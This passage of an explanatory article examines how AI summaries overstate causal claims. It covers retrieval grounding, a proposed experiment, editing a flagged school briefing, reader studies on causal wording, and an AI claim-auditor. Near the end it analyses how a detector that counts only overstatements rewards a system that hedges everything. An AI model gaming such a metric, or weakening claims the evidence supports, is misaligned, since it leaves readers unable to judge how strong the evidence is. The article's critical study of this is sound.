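Despite these problems, a grounded answer is easier to correct than an ungrounded one. Someone who opened the source for the claim about extreme weather would see that researchers had investigated only 29 events. Without a source, the reader would have to guess where the figures came from. This works only if the important claims are cited, and Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of all statements in the AI Overviews were uncited factual claims.

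Sources can also supply caveats that the model would not otherwise mention. In the University of Pennsylvania experiment, a note about the study's design more than halved the share of GPT-4.1 summaries with a causal claim. But that note was next to the finding, and the same information on page 12 of a retrieved paper might have little effect.

Human authors also misrepresent sources. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that found errors in 25.4% of citations, including major errors in 11.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the audits' error rates because the review and the audits counted different things. Most of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked had support.

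How much readers benefit from retrieval grounding depends on whether anyone checks the sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Agnoli and colleagues cite evidence that people trust AI answers more when they include citations. For a reader who never opens the sources, a citation may therefore make an unsupported causal claim more convincing. An organisation that checks every cited claim before publishing a briefing would benefit much more.

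### An experiment on retrieval and causal strength

No published experiment seems to vary retrieval and grade the causal strength of the resulting answers. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) came close in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, but they didn't control which models used retrieval. They asked eight models whether published research supported 17 medical hypotheses, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Clinicians had judged 11 of them supported. Most models accepted all 11, but none rejected more than three of the six unsupported ones.

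The three models that reported retrieving documents averaged 11.7 correct answers out of 17, compared with 12.2 for the other five. This is weak evidence about the effect of retrieval, because the models differed in many other ways and may have misreported their own retrieval. Of the 369 papers the models cited, only 103 were real and 67 supported the hypothesis. Seven of the real papers reported only an association.

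A better experiment would put the same questions to the same model under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The question | — |
| Abstracts | The question and the abstracts of five studies | The effect of having sources |
| Full texts | The same five studies in full | The effect of the methods, results and limitations |
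| Labelled full texts | The same full texts, each with a short note on its design and what it can show | The effect of making the design obvious |

The researchers would choose the five studies for each question, so that differences in search results didn't affect the comparison. The evidence should permit a direct causal claim for some questions and only an association for others. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by hedging everything. Some of the abstracts should also overclaim, because the source standard and the evidence standard give the same results when every source is careful.

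Before the model answers, experts would read the full studies and set the permitted strength for each question, so that all four conditions have the same evidence standard. For the source standard, graders would compare each answer with the text that the model received. This standard doesn't apply to the condition without retrieval because the model receives no source text.

To keep the graders of claim strength blind, an assistant could remove citations from the answers and mask phrases such as "in this cross-sectional survey." Citations would reveal that the model had sources, and such phrases could reveal that it had a design label. Other graders would see the unmasked answers, apply the source standard, and record whether the caveats were accurate. Both groups should count understatements as well as overstatements.

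Together, these results would help locate the problem. If overstatement decreased by the source standard but not by the evidence standard, the model would be repeating its sources more accurately, including their errors. If labels helped but full texts didn't, the model could use information about study design but needed help finding or applying it. If neither helped, the problem would be in how the model writes, and better retrieval would be unlikely to fix it.

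The experiment would need more than a few dozen questions. If full texts removed an overstatement on 18% of questions and introduced one on 8%, a net improvement of 10 percentage points over abstracts, the researchers would need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 800 answers for each model, before repeated runs.

A second round could replace the five chosen studies with whatever a live search returns. If overstatement then rose under the evidence standard, the researchers could compare the retrieved documents with the original five to see whether the search had returned weaker studies, more abstracts with overstated claims, or passages that leave out the study design.

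## Correcting a flagged passage and what readers take from it

Once a checker has flagged a causal claim, an editor can lower the verb, state the study's design, name rival explanations, make the causal assumption explicit, separate the finding from the recommendation, or remove the link altogether. The invented school briefing needs all six:

> **Social media and anxiety among pupils (revised).** On one day in March, 2,000 pupils aged 13 to 17 answered a questionnaire. Half reported more than three hours of social media a day. These pupils were slightly more anxious than the rest (5.6 against 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 21), but the survey cannot show why. Twice as many of them reported bullying by classmates (40% against 20%), which could account for the gap, and anxious pupils may simply go online more.
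>
> **What this means for schools.** The survey did not cover phones. A phone limit would reduce anxiety only if phone use contributes to it, and the district would have to test that separately. (Source: the city's pupil survey.)

The revision is about twice as long as the original.

| Edit | In the briefing | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the verb | "raises anxiety" becomes "were slightly more anxious" | The explicit causal claim (3 to 1) | A short, memorable statement |
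| State the design | "On one day in March" and "cannot show why" | Readers learn why the claim is limited | Extra words before the finding |
| Name rival explanations | Bullying, and anxious pupils going online | The omitted finding about bullying | Length, and perhaps a new causal story |
| Make the assumption explicit | "only if phone use contributes to it" | The unstated premise behind the advice | A conditional sentence, which is harder to read |
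| Separate finding and recommendation | A second paragraph | The survey no longer seems to support the advice | The district has no ready-made conclusion |
| Remove the link | No age of first account, no 10 p.m. | The implied story about lost sleep | Two accurate facts |

### Choosing an edit

Weakening the verb works only if the evidence supports some relationship. The claim about phones has no such support, so the editor has to remove it or turn it into an open question.

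The new wording also has to be readable. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo offer replacements for causal phrases in medical papers. They change "X increases the risk of Y" to "X was associated with a higher prevalence of Y within the specified model", which is precise but would mean little to most parents. Another replacement, "Participants with X had a higher frequency of Y", is easier to follow because it describes people instead of variables.

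When the evidence is stronger, as in the invented cohort study, stating the assumption can be better than choosing a less causal verb. Feeney and colleagues endorse advice to distinguish the causal effect from the number researchers calculate, and to state the assumptions that connect the two. An editor could write, "Heavy users became 0.5 points more anxious than similar pupils. This is the effect of heavy use only if the groups did not differ in other important ways."

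Rival explanations need care because each one also proposes a cause. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* warns that explaining why an association might exist can lead readers to believe it is causal. If the revised briefing mentioned only bullying, readers might conclude that bullying was the answer. Offering two explanations and stating that the survey can't distinguish between them should reduce that risk, although the experiments below did not test this.

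A detector may also flag the correction. "Bullying could account for the gap" has a claim strength of 2, but the survey supports only a strength of 1. The coding rules should therefore exempt explanations presented as possibilities to show what the evidence does not rule out.

### What readers said and what they wrote

Isch and colleagues, whose tests of AI summaries appear earlier, also tested corrections on people. Silicon Canals reports that they recruited 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each person one of the 28 real abstracts that GPT-4.1 summarised. Four groups read different versions and then answered questions. A fifth group of 218 people also gave their beliefs before reading.

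The researchers first asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, and all three corrections reduced agreement that it did. According to the paper's abstract, quoted by Marginal Revolution, the effect was −0.4 for a note about the study's design (95% interval −0.56 to −0.19) and −0.3 for associational wording (−0.43 to −0.07). The intervals overlap so much that neither correction clearly did better on this question. Average agreement stayed on the "agree" side of the seven-point scale in every group, including the one that read the note.

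Participants then summarised the study in their own words, and a language model coded whether each summary was causal.

| Version of the abstract | Readers | Causal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 216 | 71.3% |
| Original with a note on the design | 229 | 64.2% |
| Original with the note and feedback labelled as AI | 202 | 59.4% |
| Associational wording | 240 | 49.6% |

Rewording the abstract reduced causal summaries by about 22 percentage points (95% interval roughly 13 to 30, treating readers as independent). The note reduced them by 7 points, but this was not statistically significant (interval about −2 to 16), so the note may have helped somewhat or not at all. Adding the AI feedback to the note made no clear further difference.

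The direct question may have prompted people to think about study design, which they could ignore when writing a summary. The note also left the original causal sentence in place for them to copy. Whatever the reason, a publisher who tested the note only with the direct question would overestimate how much it changed what readers tell others.

Even so, about half of the people who read the associational version wrote a causal summary, though the text made no causal claim. A program classified the summaries, so some of these may have been mislabeled as causal. For GPT-4.1, unlike for people, the note reduced causal summaries far more than the rewording did. An editor who tests corrections on a model could therefore choose the wrong one for human readers.

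A third question was whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome. None of the corrections detectably changed the answers, and reading an abstract had changed beliefs only slightly. This matters most to the school district, because a parent's support for a phone limit depends on that belief.

The note and the AI feedback were always attached to the original causal wording, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an editor changes the wording and adds a note, as in the revised briefing. The participants were all graduates, so the results may not apply to parents with less education.

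### How readers interpret weaker wording

Research on headlines helps explain why rewording worked only partly. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another. Readers distinguished three groups:

- direct statements, such as "makes" or "increases"
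- "can" statements, such as "can increase"
- weaker statements, such as "might cause", "linked" and "associated with".

Readers did not consistently distinguish between the expressions in the third group. Changing "raises" to "may raise" should therefore make a noticeable difference to them, but changing "may raise" to "is associated with" probably won't. The second edit still makes a text more accurate, and it counts as a change on the four-step scale. Readers also took "can increase" as stronger than "might cause", so adding "can" is a poor way to hedge a claim.

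Wording that states only an association can still sound causal. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) used made-up words so that participants would have no prior beliefs about the topic. When participants read that "Denoden" was associated with a higher risk of "Flembers" and had to choose which caused the other, 87% chose Denoden as the cause. In a later study, participants could also answer that a third factor explained the association. Even then, 47% chose a causal answer when they read that one thing "is associated with" another, and most thought the first thing caused the second when the statement was about higher or lower risk.

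The usual advice is to rewrite a causal claim as "X was associated with a higher prevalence of Y", but this may still suggest causation because it closely resembles the risk statements that people read causally. Describing the people, as in "heavy users were slightly more anxious", may avoid some of this effect, but Gershman and Ullman didn't test that form.

Readers' prior beliefs also matter. Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, found that wording affected how causally statistics students interpreted a result, but that their interpretations varied much more between the studies described than between wordings. *Communicating research findings* reports that many readers saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects", and that their judgements were related to their prior beliefs. That study covered only three topics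 and used a convenience sample.

A newer experiment seems at first sight to contradict the headline research. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes a study at Arizona State University of claims about Tylenol (paracetamol) and autism. Participants agreed at similar rates that Tylenol "causes" autism, "increases risk" of it and has "a mere link" to it, although those with a college degree were less likely to agree with "causes".

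People in the headline experiments judged what a sentence meant, often with other wordings to compare it with, while people in the Tylenol study reported whether they agreed with a claim about the world. Isch and colleagues found a similar split. Their corrections changed how people described a study but had no detectable effect on what those people believed would happen if the supposed cause changed. These results suggest that editing a briefing can reduce the causal claims readers attribute to it but is less likely to change beliefs they already held.

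### Whether a correction survives retelling

Parents may hear about the briefing from a newsletter or another parent. In a randomised trial of press releases, Adams and colleagues tested how well corrections survive this kind of retelling. They suggested wording that matched the evidence and an explicit statement about causation, such as that an observational study could not show that wine caused an increase in cancer risk.

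News stories contained such a caveat in 15% of cases when the researchers had suggested one and 10% when they had not, a difference that could have been due to chance. Press offices had accepted only 59% of the suggested caveats, and some press releases in the comparison group already had one. The contrast is clearer, though not randomised, when the press releases are grouped by whether they actually contained a caveat: 20% of news stories included one when the press release did, compared with under 1% when it did not.

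The wording of the claim itself seemed to carry over better from press releases to news. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release headline was, compared with 23% when it was not. This agrees with the reader experiment, where changing the sentence affected people's summaries more than adding a note beside it.

The two corrections may work better together, but the trial was too small to test combinations reliably. Headlines matched the evidence in 62% of cases when the researchers suggested both, compared with 49% for wording alone, 52% for the statement alone and 52% for neither. This pattern did not reappear when the researchers sorted press releases by their final content.

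The trial found no sign that cautious text loses readers, as editors may fear. 55% of press releases attracted news coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording. The trial paper also cites experiments by Bott, Boivin and colleagues in which caveats made researchers seem less confident but did not make readers less interested.

### A separate checker in the workflow

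An organisation can have one model write a briefing and another check it before publication. The checker should receive the briefing and the survey report in a fresh session, without the writer's reasoning. It returns each flagged sentence with the report passage that limits its claim, and an editor chooses the correction.

In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested a similar step in a system of 30 AI agents that writes scientific papers. Before drafting, one agent compiles a ledger of the claims that the data support, with the scope and strength of each. Another agent, the claim auditor, later compares the paper's sentences with the ledger.

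For one test, Nguyen and Bagci altered six claims in a finished paper to go beyond the evidence. The auditor flagged all six in each of three runs. It also raised two false alarms among the untouched claims, of which there were 19 in each run. Six out of six is encouraging, but a checker that catches only 54% of such errors would catch all six about 2.5% of the time. Repeating the test on the same sentences adds little information about how the auditor would do on others.

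The false-alarm rate of 2 in 57 probably looks better than it should, because the original run had already judged the untouched claims acceptable. Both false alarms involved explanations of how something worked that the paper had argued for but not measured. Nguyen and Bagci concede that a careful co-author might have flagged them too.

The auditor did worse on errors that nobody had planted. In five finished papers, two people labelled five claims as overreaching and 173 as acceptable. The auditor flagged three of the five overreaching claims and 24 of the acceptable ones, so 24 of its 27 flags were false alarms.

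The planted errors were easier to catch, partly because many of them contradicted a specific statement. One changed a result from "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". Another claimed better performance than other noise-robust methods, where the original text had admitted that the study made no comparison with them. The natural errors sounded like fair summaries. One paper claimed that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind. The auditor had approved similar wording in that paper because it matched a narrower claim in the ledger.

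Nguyen and Bagci then required the auditor to list what each study had not tested before checking the claims. The auditor caught four of the five errors but also flagged 21 acceptable sentences. Nguyen and Bagci wrote this rule after seeing the human labels, so the improvement may not carry over to new papers. Most of the errors were overgeneralisations. The closest to a causal error was a claim that credited a result to one component when several had changed at once, and the two people disagreed about whether it was wrong.

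Listing the limits is still sensible for the school briefing. The list would include phones, sleep, the order of events and the effect of restricting phone use. A word search could then flag "limit phone use", but it would miss what the briefing implies about lost sleep. The district could also ask a few people to summarise the revised briefing in their own words, which is a harder test than asking them whether it proves anything.

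### When a correction goes too far

In Scientist Crew, a writer has to change every sentence that the auditor flags. At the rate in the five papers, the writer would change eight acceptable sentences for every overreaching one. Some changes might be harmless, but others could weaken claims that the evidence supports.

The claim "The cap reduced anxiety among these pupils", from the district's coin-toss trial, had a permitted strength of 3. Changing it to "the cap may have reduced anxiety" introduces an error, because the weaker wording gives the district less reason to act than its evidence does. Readers treat "may" and "associated with" as similar, so they would also have trouble telling this trial from the one-day survey. The press release trial did not have this problem because its suggested wording used direct verbs for experiments.

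A detector that counts only overstatements rewards excessive hedging. Suppose two AI systems each write 100 claims, 60 based on surveys with a permitted strength of 1 and 40 based on sound trials with a permitted strength of 3. System A uses causal language for all 40 trial claims but also for six of the survey claims. System B writes "is associated with" for all 100.

| | Overstated | Understated | Matches the evidence |
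|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| System B | 0% | 40% | 60% |

B looks perfect if only overstatements are counted. If a company used that score to train or choose a model, it would end up with one whose readers couldn't tell from the wording how strong the evidence was. The two kinds of error can do different amounts of harm, so the district should see both rates. Six false claims that a phone limit works might do more harm than 40 overly cautious reports of trials, or less if the trials concern a treatment that pupils need.

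Instructions that tell a model to be cautious can also make it hedge claims that the evidence supports. Isch and colleagues tested their caution prompt on summaries of cross-sectional articles, where weaker wording was nearly always an improvement. The results don't show whether the prompt would also make a model hedge the findings of a sound trial. A prompt can at least address this risk by asking the model to match each claim to the study's design and to use a direct verb where the design supports one.
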